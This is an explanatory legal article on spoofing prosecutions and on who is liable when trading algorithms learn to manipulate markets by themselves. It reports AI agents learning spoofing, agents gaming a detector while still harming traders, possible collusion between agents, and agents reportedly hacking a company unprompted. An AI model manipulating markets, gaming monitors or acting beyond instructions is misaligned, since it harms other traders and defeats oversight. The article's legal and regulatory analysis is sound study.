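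The trading statistics were consistent with Park's account. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, 35.61% of Coscia's small orders traded but only 0.08% of his large ones. His average order was about 16 times as large as his average trade, while for other traders the ratio ranged from 0.9 to 2.6. Only 0.57% of his large orders stayed in the market for more than a second, compared with 65% of those from other high-frequency traders.

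Coscia's lawyers could point out that high-frequency traders cancel 98% of their orders, but the difference between his small and large orders was much harder to explain. A compliance director at another exchange testified that traders normally place orders of roughly one size and cancel them at one rate.

Coscia told the CFTC that, after watching the screen for years, he noticed that more trading took place when one side of the book was larger than the other. Asked why the programs protected the large orders from being filled but not the small ones, he answered, "That's just how it was programmed." A jury convicted him on all counts and he received a three-year sentence, which the appeal court upheld. Ripple wrote that no single piece of evidence necessarily proves spoofing, but the cancellation rules seem to have mattered most, because they explained the statistics and Park could say who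 had asked for the rules.

### Navinder Sarao and his programmer

Navinder Sarao traded S&P 500 futures from London. His program placed several large sell orders at successive prices above the best ask and moved them whenever the market moved, so that other traders saw the orders but rarely filled them. According to the US Justice Department, it changed or replaced these orders more than 19,000 times on May 6, 2010, the day of the "flash crash", when US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes.

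Sarao asked software developers for features that would keep his large orders from trading, and complained to one of them that his spoofs kept getting filled. Such messages made it hard for him to claim that he wanted those orders to trade. He pleaded guilty in 2016 to spoofing and wire fraud, cooperated with prosecutors, and in 2020 received a year of home detention.

One of the developers was Jitesh Thakkar, whose company had built Sarao a "back-of-book" function. As other orders arrived, the function kept sending Sarao's order to the back of the queue, where it was least likely to trade. Prosecutors charged Thakkar with conspiracy and with aiding and abetting spoofing, and Sarao testified at the trial in 2019. The judge acquitted Thakkar of conspiracy because there was no evidence of an agreement between the two men. The jury could not reach a verdict on the other charges, and prosecutors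 dropped the case. Ten of twelve jurors had reportedly favoured acquittal.

An honest trader has little use for a function that keeps giving up an order's place in the queue, so the feature is fairly strong evidence of the intent of whoever asked for it, but weaker evidence of the programmer's. Thakkar's lawyers argued that he had sold a tool without knowing that the customer would use it to spoof. The prosecution had the code and Sarao's testimony, but no message in which Thakkar acknowledged the plan.

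### Athena's closing trades

Athena Capital Research, a high-frequency firm in New York, moved prices with real trades, so prosecutors or regulators could not prove their case by showing an intent to cancel. Nasdaq sets closing prices in an auction at the end of each day. When buy orders in the auction exceeded sell orders, Athena agreed to sell the missing shares at the closing price and bought those shares in the ordinary market beforehand. In the last two seconds of trading, an algorithm the firm called Gravy made a burst of further purchases.

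Suppose, with invented numbers, that Athena has agreed to sell 10,000 shares in the auction. It buys 9,000 of them at $20.00. Gravy then buys the last 1,000 and pushes the price to $20.02, which becomes the closing price. The late purchases cost at most $20 more than they would have at $20.00, but they raise Athena's auction revenue by $200.

Athena needed the shares, so it had an ordinary reason to buy them. The timing was suspicious, but a firm might also buy late because it doesn't know until then how many shares it will need. To show intent, the SEC relied on the firm's internal records. Employees had used a spreadsheet to measure how far an early version of Gravy moved prices, and wrote of "owning the game". Staff were reminded in an email to make the Gravy trades large enough. After Nasdaq sent the firm an alert about its trading, a manager wrote that they should not "kill the golden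 goose".

The spreadsheet is ambiguous on its own, because any careful firm measures its price impact to reduce it. Together with an instruction to trade larger amounts, it suggests that Athena wanted the impact. The firm paid a $1 million penalty in 2014 without admitting or denying the SEC's findings, so no court tested this evidence.

### Private suits based on order records

A private investor or company that sues a trading firm for spoofing can't get the firm's code or emails until discovery, when the two sides exchange documents. The case reaches discovery only if the judge doesn't dismiss it first. To avoid dismissal under the US Private Securities Litigation Reform Act, the plaintiff must state specific facts that strongly suggest scienter, and scienter must explain those facts at least as convincingly as any innocent explanation.

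Plaintiffs have tried to meet this standard with order records alone. The hedge fund Harrington sued the brokerage arms of several banks over trading in Concordia, a drug company whose shares fell from $28.03 to $3.13 in 2016. It alleged about 100,000 episodes of spoofing. In 2022 Judge Schofield, in *Harrington Global Opportunity Fund v. CIBC World Markets*, let the spoofing claims proceed after looking for four signs of intent in the alleged trading:

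- the trader cancels orders within milliseconds
- the cancellations follow a partial fill of a large order or a complete fill of a small one
- the large orders wait behind other traders' smaller orders, where they are less likely to trade
- the orders on one side of the book are much larger than those on the other

The second sign, which comes from the Coscia ruling, is weaker evidence here. Park could testify that Coscia's programs contained a rule to cancel after a fill, but Harrington could show only that cancellations had followed fills, which also happens when a market maker revises its offers after a trade. Harrington alleged that the banks' algorithms had produced the pattern either by design or through recklessness. *Banks Must Continue Fighting Hedge Fund's Spoofing Claims* (Konnath, 2023) reports that the court again refused to dismiss the claims in 2023.

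Northwest Biotherapeutics, which develops cancer vaccines, has sued seven firms, including Citadel Securities and Virtu. It alleges that they spoofed its shares from December 2017 to August 2022, and lists 2,849 episodes in a 214-page exhibit. The firms argued unsuccessfully that this didn't establish scienter. Northwest Biotherapeutics' *Plaintiff's Response to Defendants' Objections to Magistrate Judge Stein's Report and Recommendation* (2025) quotes an appeal court that justified some leniency in such cases because manipulation can involve facts "solely within the defendant's knowledge".

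The company had more trouble linking the spoofing to its losses. The court dismissed an earlier version of the complaint in 2024 for this reason alone, according to Stein's *Report and Recommendation* (2025). Northwest had sold new shares to investors and lenders, often at prices based on an average of several closing prices, and had to explain how a spoof lasting seconds could have lowered those sale prices. Stein accepted the revised explanation for sales priced from the close on a day with spoofing. In March 2025 the district judge let the case proceed for some but not all of the losses, according to Bloomberg Law's *Citadel Securities, Virtu Must Face Biotech Stock Spoof Suit* (2025). One defendant, Canaccord, sought to settle in the spring of 2026, which left six defendants, according to Bloomberg Law's *Northwest Bio Settles With Canaccord in Stock Manipulation Suit* (2026).

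At this stage a judge has to assume that the alleged facts are true. At trial, the low number of episodes may be a problem for Northwest. It alleges 2,849 episodes across seven firms and almost five years, or about one per firm every three trading days, while Coscia repeated his cycle tens of thousands of times in ten weeks. A market maker that changes its offers all day will sometimes cancel a large sell order just after buying a few shares, and a search through five years of records will find those occasions. The inference of intent would be much stronger if Northwest showed that the pattern occurred more often than chance would produce, or that the firms canceled large and small orders at very different rates, as Coscia did.

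Companies are still bringing similar cases. In March 2026 a judge allowed most of Quantum BioPharma's suit against the brokerage arms of two Canadian banks to proceed, finding it plausible that the brokerages had acted recklessly (Perera, *BioPharma Spoofing Suit Against Canadian Banks Proceeds*, 2026). Genius Group, an education company, sued Citadel Securities and Virtu in November 2025 and wanted to represent other investors too. The court has limited the case to the company's own claims, according to Virtu's lawyers (Paul, Weiss, *Virtu Wins Rare Victory at the Lead-Plaintiff Stage*, 2026).

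### Evidence that a learned strategy would lack

Courts can infer intent from a hand-written program because somebody decided what it should do. Coscia gave Park instructions in "if/then" form, such as how many contracts to bid for when the spread was two ticks wide. Starkweather and Nelken point out that even a neural network's developers may be unable to say why it produced a particular result. In that case, the program's order pattern is no longer evidence of what anyone intended.

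The developers of a learning agent might have asked only for profit, so nobody would have asked for a decoy. Coscia needed years in front of a screen to notice that lopsided order books attract trades. The market-making algorithm studied by Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas exploits much the same regularity without any trader having to notice it first. Investigators would have nobody like Coscia to question about where the idea came from.

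A trading program might also lack cancellation rules like Coscia's. The agent in Byrd's experiment chose at every step whether to cancel, so its program contained no decision to cancel when it placed a bid. In the model by Cartea and his co-authors, unfilled orders expire automatically, and the market maker sometimes prefers that its large order be filled. The US definition of spoofing depends on what the trader plans when placing the order, and neither program has a component that clearly corresponds to such a plan.

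Experiments on the program could replace some of this evidence. Investigators could run it thousands of times in a simulated market and count how often it lets a large order trade. They could also retrain it in a market where other traders ignore the order book. If the large orders disappeared, their purpose was probably to make others react. Dou and his colleagues used a similar method when they removed the last price from their agents' inputs. But the simulated traders would have to behave enough like real ones, and the tests would not show whether anyone at the firm knew what the orders were for.

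Developers of a learning agent could have a stronger defense than Thakkar, whose customer asked him for a suspicious feature. But staff might still write incriminating messages once the agent was trading. Athena's remark about the golden goose came after an alert from Nasdaq. If a firm's staff received a similar alert about a learned strategy, understood it and left the agent running, their emails would be evidence of knowledge only from that day on. The law firm Ropes & Gray advises firms with AI trading tools to document their users' intent and audit the algorithms regularly. A firm documenting intent in advance would probably write only that it wanted lawful profits, so the audits are likely to be better evidence of what it knew.

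The order records would be the same. In Europe they could be enough for a civil case, because the regulator would mainly have to show that the orders gave a false or misleading signal. In the United States they might get a private suit past the first stage, as they did for Harrington and Northwest. But in discovery the plaintiff would find no programmer like Park and no request for a decoy, and would have to argue that letting the program trade at all was reckless.

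## Who is liable when an algorithm taught itself to manipulate

Some lawyers think nobody may be liable for a manipulative strategy that an agent discovers by itself. The lawyer Joseph Hall writes in Davis Polk's *Agentic AI and securities law* (2026) that manipulation law has always been "built around an actor whose intent is to mislead the market". According to Davis Polk's summary of another article in the same series, liability depends on linking conduct to particular people and assessing their intent and control.

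### The argument for a gap

The argument has four premises:

1. Manipulation requires a guilty state of mind, which means intent or at least recklessness.
2. A trading algorithm has no state of mind that the law recognises.
3. Nobody who built, used or supervised the algorithm sought the manipulation or foresaw it.
4. A firm can have a guilty state of mind only through somebody who works for it.

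If all four premises are true, the algorithm, the staff and the firm are all innocent. The last premise usually goes unstated, but without it the firm might be guilty even if every employee was innocent.

Suppose a firm trains an agent to trade one company's stock, with profit as its only reward. A month after the firm connects it to an exchange, the agent starts bidding for 3,000 shares at a time, selling 300 to traders who react to the bid, and then cancelling it. It does this 500 times a day and gains about $3 each time, or about $1,500 a day.

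In the "unnoticed" version, the developers have no particular reason to expect spoofing and nobody notices it. In the "flagged" version, the firm's surveillance system raises an alert, a compliance officer works out what the agent is doing, and the managers leave it running because it makes money. In the "forewarned" version, there is no alert, but the developers have read about Byrd's experiment, in which an agent learned to spoof, and did not test their own agent for it.

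Under US law the argument works best for the unnoticed version. The table shows how far six replies reach.

| Reply | Premise it rejects | Unnoticed | Flagged | Forewarned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recklessness is enough | Nobody had a guilty state of mind (3) | No | Yes | Possibly |
| The firm knew after a warning | Nobody foresaw it (3) | No | Yes, from the warning on | No |
| The firm failed to supervise | None, since this is a separate offence | If a competent firm would have noticed | Yes | Probably |
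| The firm knew what its staff knew between them | A firm needs one guilty person (4) | If several people each knew a part | Yes | Possibly |
| The programmer's state of mind counts | Nobody foresaw it (3) | No | Yes | If the developers meant to profit from it |
| Objective standards apply to algorithms | The algorithm's lack of a mind matters (2) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Recklessness and warnings

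The US spoofing ban requires more than recklessness, but recklessness is enough under the CFTC's broader anti-fraud rule and, in most courts, under section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act. The managers in the flagged version easily meet the recklessness standard because they knew what the algorithm was doing.

The case is harder if the developers had been warned that their agent might learn to spoof. A regulator would point out that Byrd's agent learned to spoof within ten days of training, and that the firm gave its own agent the same kind of reward and the same ability to place and cancel orders. The firm could reply that the victims in Byrd's market never adapted, and that Nandi and colleagues found no measurable gain when they ran a scripted spoof in a standard simulated market. On present evidence this is a fairly good defence, since the developers knew that spoofing was possible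 but not that it was an obvious danger. The defence would be much weaker if the firm had trained the agent in a simulator where other traders react to waiting orders.

A standard based on what developers actually knew rewards firms for staying ignorant, because developers who read the research run a greater legal risk than those who don't.

A warning makes the case against the firm much simpler, and a regulator could even try to use the spoofing ban. The managers knew that the profit came from bids the agent would cancel, and every morning they chose to let it place more. Even if they say they wanted only the profit, they presumably wanted the false bids too. A court might still insist on finding a person who intended to cancel a particular order. The argument would also be weaker for an agent like the market maker studied by Cartea and colleagues, which sometimes gained more when its large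 order was filled.

The warning also has to be informative. If a surveillance program flags as many orders as Fabre and Challet's did, a compliance officer learns very little from one alert. A firm might therefore receive thousands of alerts without anyone knowing that its agent spoofs.

### Supervision and the firm's knowledge

A regulator who can't prove manipulation may be able to charge the firm with poor supervision. The CFTC requires firms registered with it to supervise their trading diligently, and a firm can break this rule without intending to manipulate. This reply is consistent with all four premises, because failing to supervise is a different offence from manipulation.

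A firm might be liable for failing to supervise its trading agent even if it did not notice the manipulation. If the agent cancelled five hundred bids a day, each ten times the size of the sale that preceded the cancellation, its trading would look much like Michael Coscia's. An ordinary surveillance system should have caught this, so the firm would have to explain why its own did not. If the agent had learned something subtler, the firm could more plausibly say that no competent supervisor would have noticed. The US supervision rule also does not cover unregistered firms, which include some that trade only their own money.

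In Britain, the Senior Managers and Certification Regime makes named managers accountable for the parts of a firm they run. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus*, published in April 2025, mentions the regime alongside market conduct rules as an existing protection against manipulation by AI.

Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, went further in a 2024 speech. According to Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?*, he said that a manager who uses a highly complex trading engine has chosen it over a simpler model, and that if the difference between the two causes a problem, "that difference is the manager's responsibility". On this view, managers are responsible for all three versions, because each began with a decision to use a program that nobody fully understood. Hall was giving a personal opinion, though, and under the existing British regime,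 a manager who took reasonable steps to prevent a breach has a defence.

Another reply is that the firm may have known what no single employee did. US law usually treats what employees do and know in the course of their work as the company's own acts and knowledge. Suppose a developer knows that the agent places large bids, a compliance officer knows that it cancels nearly all of them, and a trader has noticed that the profits come from sales made in between. None of them knows that the agent is spoofing, but a court could combine what they know and find that the firm knew.

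In 1987, a US appeals court allowed the separate knowledge of a company's employees to be combined and attributed to the company, in a case about a bank that had failed to report large cash withdrawals. Courts have been far more reluctant to infer an intent to deceive this way, and with good reason, since three people who each know a harmless fact have not jointly decided to cheat anyone. Combining knowledge also doesn't help when nobody at the firm knew anything relevant.

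### The programmer's state of mind

In *Quoine v B2C2*, the Singapore Court of Appeal (2020) had to decide whose knowledge counts when two programs trade with each other. B2C2 made markks on a cryptocurrency exchange run by Quoine. B2C2's programmer, Maxime Boonen, had set its software to offer ether at 10 bitcoin per ether, about 250 times the market price, whenever the order book was nearly empty. In April 2017 Quoine failed to make some necessary changes to its systems. The order book thinned out, and the exchange's software forced some customers to buy ether at B2C2's price.

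Quoine cancelled the trades, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract. Quoine argued that the customers had bought by mistake, and that Boonen had set the price to profit from such mistakes.

The court reasoned that a deterministic program, which always gives the same output for the same input, does only what its programmer made it do, so the relevant knowledge is the programmer's. Knowing of a type of mistake can be enough, even if the programmer didn't foresee the exact one. The court would also consider anything that the programmer, or the person running the program, learned before the trade. Someone who discovers the problem later and leaves the program running to exploit it can't rely on having been innocent when they wrote the code.

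B2C2 won. Boonen had included the price mainly to protect the firm if something unexpected happened, and thought anyone was unlikely to trade at it. The court said Boonen would have had to foresee "a perfect storm of events".

If a court applied the same reasoning to manipulation, the managers in the flagged version would clearly be responsible, because they learned of the problem and carried on. The developers in the forewarned version knew of the type of conduct, which counts against them. But the Singapore court also asked whether the programmer had acted to take advantage of the mistake, and these developers had not set out to profit from spoofing. They would be in a worse position if they had skipped the test because they feared the result, since the court treated wilful blindness ("shutting one's eyes to the obvious") as actual knowledge.

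The court's reasoning fails when no one noticed that the algorithm had learned to manipulate. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* raises the question of whose mental state is relevant when the program is not deterministic and no person is involved at the time of the contract. Part of the difficulty is that "deterministic" can mean that a program always gives the same output for the same input, or that its programmer chose that output. An agent that has finished training and always picks the action with the highest table entry is deterministic only in the first sense, but the court's argument depends more on the second. The case was also a contract dispute over whether to undo some trades, so courts elsewhere may hesitate to apply it to fines or prison sentences.

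### Objective standards

In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin propose judging AI programs by standards similar to those the law often applies to people without examining their thoughts. A driver who was less careful than a reasonable person would have been is negligent, whatever the driver was thinking. Similarly, a court could presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does, without looking for a guilty programmer. Ayres and Balkin also argue that nobody should get a lighter duty of care by replacing a human employee with a program.

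An employee who placed the same 500 bids a day would probably be found to have spoofed. Under this proposal the firm would be equally liable for the agent, in all three versions.

The proposal is hard to apply to spoofing, because intent is what separates spoofing from ordinary cancellation. Unlike an accused employee, an agent can't offer an innocent explanation for the pattern. The retraining experiments described earlier could partly fill this gap, if the simulated market was realistic enough, by showing whether the large bids had any use except to make other traders react. The court would in effect be applying Perdue's test of economic purpose to the program. This seems the most workable form of an objective standard, because investigators can try to establish what the bids were useful for without having to determine a state of mind.

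Presumed intent is also much easier to accept for a fine on a firm than for a prison sentence, because if nobody had noticed what the algorithm learned, a developer would go to prison for an intention that nobody had.

### How far European rules close the gap

European civil rules do not depend on the first premise. If the agent's bids gave a false or misleading signal, the firm has broken the Market Abuse Regulation in all three versions, whatever its staff knew. Butler reports in *Trading bots are evolving* that Filippo Annunziata, who teaches financial law at Bocconi University, thinks the EU's rules should stay as they are.

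US and European law differ most when nobody can explain why the agent acted as it did. In the United States, the authorities have to prove intent, so an opaque program helps the defendant. Under the European regulation, the firm has to justify the order, which is difficult if it doesn't know why its agent placed it.

Individual employees are better protected from liability than the firm. The regulation applies to people who took part in the firm's decision to carry out the activity, and if the algorithm learned to spoof without anyone noticing, nobody made that decision. Criminal prosecution generally still requires intent.

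Intent may also become relevant again when the regulator has to say what was false about the signal, since anyone could have sold shares to the agent at the price it was bidding. When a person spoofs, the bid is misleading because they secretly plan to cancel it, but the agent may have no such plan. A regulator could argue from statistics instead. If an agent cancels 99.9% of its large bids but trades a third of its small orders, other traders who take the large bids seriously will almost always be wrong. That is a sensible meaning of "misleading", though it becomes harder to apply as the rates for large and small orders get closer.

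Someone has to notice the trading, however, before anyone can be held liable for it. Azzutti identifies three weaknesses in European supervision: regulators rely on trading venues for help, data are not always available, and nobody supervises across markets. An agent that places bids on one exchange and sells on another could exploit all three without being designed to. Two firms' agents might also split the bidding and selling between them, as the market makers that Cartea and colleagues trained together did. Goldstein told Euronews that algorithms don't send emails or hold meetings, so the traditional ways of detecting collusion don't work on them.

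Azzutti recommends shared surveillance technology across the EU and closer attention to trading behaviour, and considers simulated markets as a tool for regulators. These proposals would help most with strategies that resemble known ones, since a detector trained on human spoofers may miss a strategy no human has used.

### Liability for harm, and strict liability

Some reformers would change the definition of manipulation. Azzutti proposes one centred on harm, backed by several layers of criminal and administrative liability. Fletcher would require proof of both harm and intent, which would widen the liability gap, since it could be closed only if harm replaced intent.

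A definition based on harm would suit learning agents, since nobody would have to look for a state of mind. But each spoof in the example costs other traders only a few dollars, and honest trades cause losses too. A pension fund that sells a million shares lowers the price for other sellers. The definition therefore needs some further condition to exclude the fund, such as an artificial price or the lack of an economic purpose, and people would disagree about that condition as they already do about manipulation.

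Strict liability would make a firm pay for any manipulation by its agent, however careful it had been. The firm receives the profits and controls the training, so it is in the best position to reduce the risk. The fine would have to allow for the manipulation that nobody detects:

smallest deterrent fine = gain from manipulation / chance of detection

If the agent in the example spoofs for 100 days, the firm gains $150,000. With a 5% chance of detection, any fine below $3 million would leave spoofing profitable on average.

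Strict liability settles who is liable for an algorithm's manipulation, but not which conduct counts as manipulation. If the US definition of spoofing no longer required an intent to cancel, it would cover any bid or offer that a trader cancels, including most of those a market maker places. Market makers would widen their spreads to cover the fines, at the expense of the investors the law is meant to protect. Strict liability could work only with a new definition that doesn't mention intent, such as one based on economic purpose.

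A milder complaint is that strict liability would push firms back towards simpler programs. That may not be much of a loss. JPMorgan gave up a complex currency model because it could not explain the model to clients. Jonathan Hall's argument about complexity implies that firms should have to weigh this drawback.

### Negligence

Under a negligence rule, a firm would be liable only if it had failed to take reasonable care. US judges sometimes express this as a comparison, known as the Hand formula:

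a firm is negligent if cost of precaution < probability of harm × size of harm

Suppose a test that reliably reveals spoofing costs $50,000, and an agent that learned to spoof would do $5 million of harm before anyone stopped it. If the agent has a 2% chance of learning to spoof, the expected harm is $100,000, so a firm that skips the test is negligent. At 0.5%, the expected harm is $25,000, which is less than the cost of the test, so skipping it is not negligent.

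Nobody knows which of these figures is closer to the truth. The experiments in simulated markets show that learned spoofing is possible, but they give no usable estimate of how often it would happen on a real exchange. Courts would judge each firm after the event, when the danger looks more obvious than it did before. Over time they might ask only whether a firm had followed industry practice, which would let the industry set its own standard.

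The burden of proof matters as much as the liability standard. The firm holds all of the agent's training records, and a trader who lost money to the agent has no access to them. US law already shifts the burden in some cases. For example, underwriters of a new share issue can escape liability for a false statement in the offering documents by proving that they investigated properly.

The FAIRR bill, introduced in the US Senate in 2023, took a similar approach to AI. It would have made anyone who deploys an AI model liable for what it does, unless they had taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. This is in substance negligence with the burden of proof on the firm, although some lawyers call it strict liability. The rule would cover the forewarned version, in which the developers knew of the risk and ran no test, and it would probably spare a careful firm in the unnoticed one. It is the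 most promising of the proposals to change liability, but it still needs a definition of manipulation that does not require intent.

### Safeguards and records

Regulators could also set requirements for firms to meet before an agent starts trading. Annunziata suggests building circuit breakers into AI trading tools, which would make the tools stop before there was a risk of manipulation. Regulators could also require firms to include a penalty for spoofing in the agent's reward, or to show that the agent does not manipulate a simulated market.

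Each of these requires measuring manipulation, and a learning agent may evade the measure. The agents that Byrd guided with a detector had very low spoofing scores, but the traders who read the order book still lost heavily. A firm with agents like these would have passed an official test based on the detector and could have used the result in its defence.

A simulator can expose spoofing only if its simulated traders react to the agent's orders, but agents also learn to spoof from those reactions. A firm could train its agent on fixed historical data and use the reactive simulator only for testing, but the agent would then learn nothing about how its own orders move prices, which an execution algorithm badly needs to know.

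A more modest reform would require a firm to keep records of every version of the agent, the reward it used, its training data, and every alert and what staff did about it. Investigators would need these records for any retraining experiment. The records would also show which version of the running example had taken place, since the versions differ in what people knew and when.

Storing the records would be expensive for a firm that retrains hundreds of agents every night. The records could also make firms less willing to investigate themselves, because an internal study that found signs of spoofing would flag a case that had gone unnoticed, while a firm that never looked would have no such finding on file.

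Tom Lin, a law professor at Temple University, wants US authorities to seek heavier penalties from financial firms for misconduct involving AI, but to be lenient with those that tried to prevent it, according to The Regulatory Review's *AI and the Future of Market Manipulation*. A "culpability score", like the one the Justice Department already uses for companies, would go up with aggravating factors and down with a strong compliance programme. Lin would pursue this approach through individual cases, because legislation is too slow to keep up with the technology.

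Critics of regulation by enforcement object that firms can't tell in advance what the rules are, and that similar violations may bring very different penalties. Lin accepts that the authorities would have to publish clear guidance. In the last article of the series, which Davis Polk summarises, Joseph Hall calls for prompt legislation by Congress instead of the "trial-and-error enforcement approach we tried with crypto". Hall has the better case on learned manipulation, because heavier penalties are useful only after a violation has been proved, and in the unnoticed version the authorities can't prove one under the present US definition of spoofing.

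### What regulators have said

In *Financial Stability in Focus*, the Bank of England warned that AI models might facilitate collusion or other manipulation, and that such behaviour might emerge "without the human manager's intention or awareness". It added that a model could learn that it earns more when markets are under stress, and then act to make stress more likely. The Bank did not propose a new offence. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Jonathan Hall repeated the warning about collusion among autonomous trading agents.

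The Bank has become less confident about the existing rules. FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach* quotes the Bank's deputy governor, Sarah Breeden, as saying in June 2026 that regulatory frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents". She also thought it unrealistic for a person to check everything an agent does. But according to now Finance's *AI丨英央行官員:智能體興起或引發市場崩盤* (2026), she insisted that a human must be responsible for each model. These positions are compatible only if people can be responsible for actions they never reviewed, which is close to strict liability.

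The Bank and other central banks are also testing how language-model agents behave as portfolio managers in a simulated market, as BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes. The main concern is that many agents might react in the same way at once. The central banks could presumably use the same simulator to test whether any agents learn to manipulate the market.

The FCA, which would bring most British cases, has mainly restated what it already expects of firms. The law firm Burges Salmon says recent speeches by the FCA and the Bank of England changed nothing specific, although both regulators now speak of a "step change" caused by AI agents. In a survey they published jointly in October 2026, only 2% of the responding financial firms said they used agents with broad autonomy, and another 22% said they used agents with conditional autonomy, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous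 financial AI* (2026). The survey covered all financial services, so it doesn't show how many of these agents trade.

ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, told Euronews in 2025 that manipulation by AI bots was "a realistic concern", but that it had no specific information or statistics on this already happening.

Statements from the US agencies have been more general. Ropes & Gray notes that the CFTC has set up an Innovation Task Force and that the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, has spoken about the risk of technological abuse in the markets. In July 2026, LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* reported that both agencies were working on frameworks for governing AI, just as the broker Robinhood launched a service that lets AI agents trade in customers' accounts.

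Services like Robinhood's make liability harder to assign. In the running example, one firm trained the agent, ran it and kept the profit. If a customer's agent spoofs, the customer may have typed only a sentence about making money, while the broker carried the orders and a third company built the model. Each can say that another was in a better position to prevent the spoofing. Business Quarter reports that the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee has identified accountability, liability and compensation as unresolved questions for agents that act for consumers.

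No enforcement case appears to have been based on a strategy that an algorithm learned by itself. In the cases described earlier, people chose the strategies, or allegedly did. The closest precedent is an incident outside finance in which OpenAI's agents hacked another company without human instruction. Joseph Hall discusses it in *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets* and asks what could replace scienter if no person were behind a financial crime.
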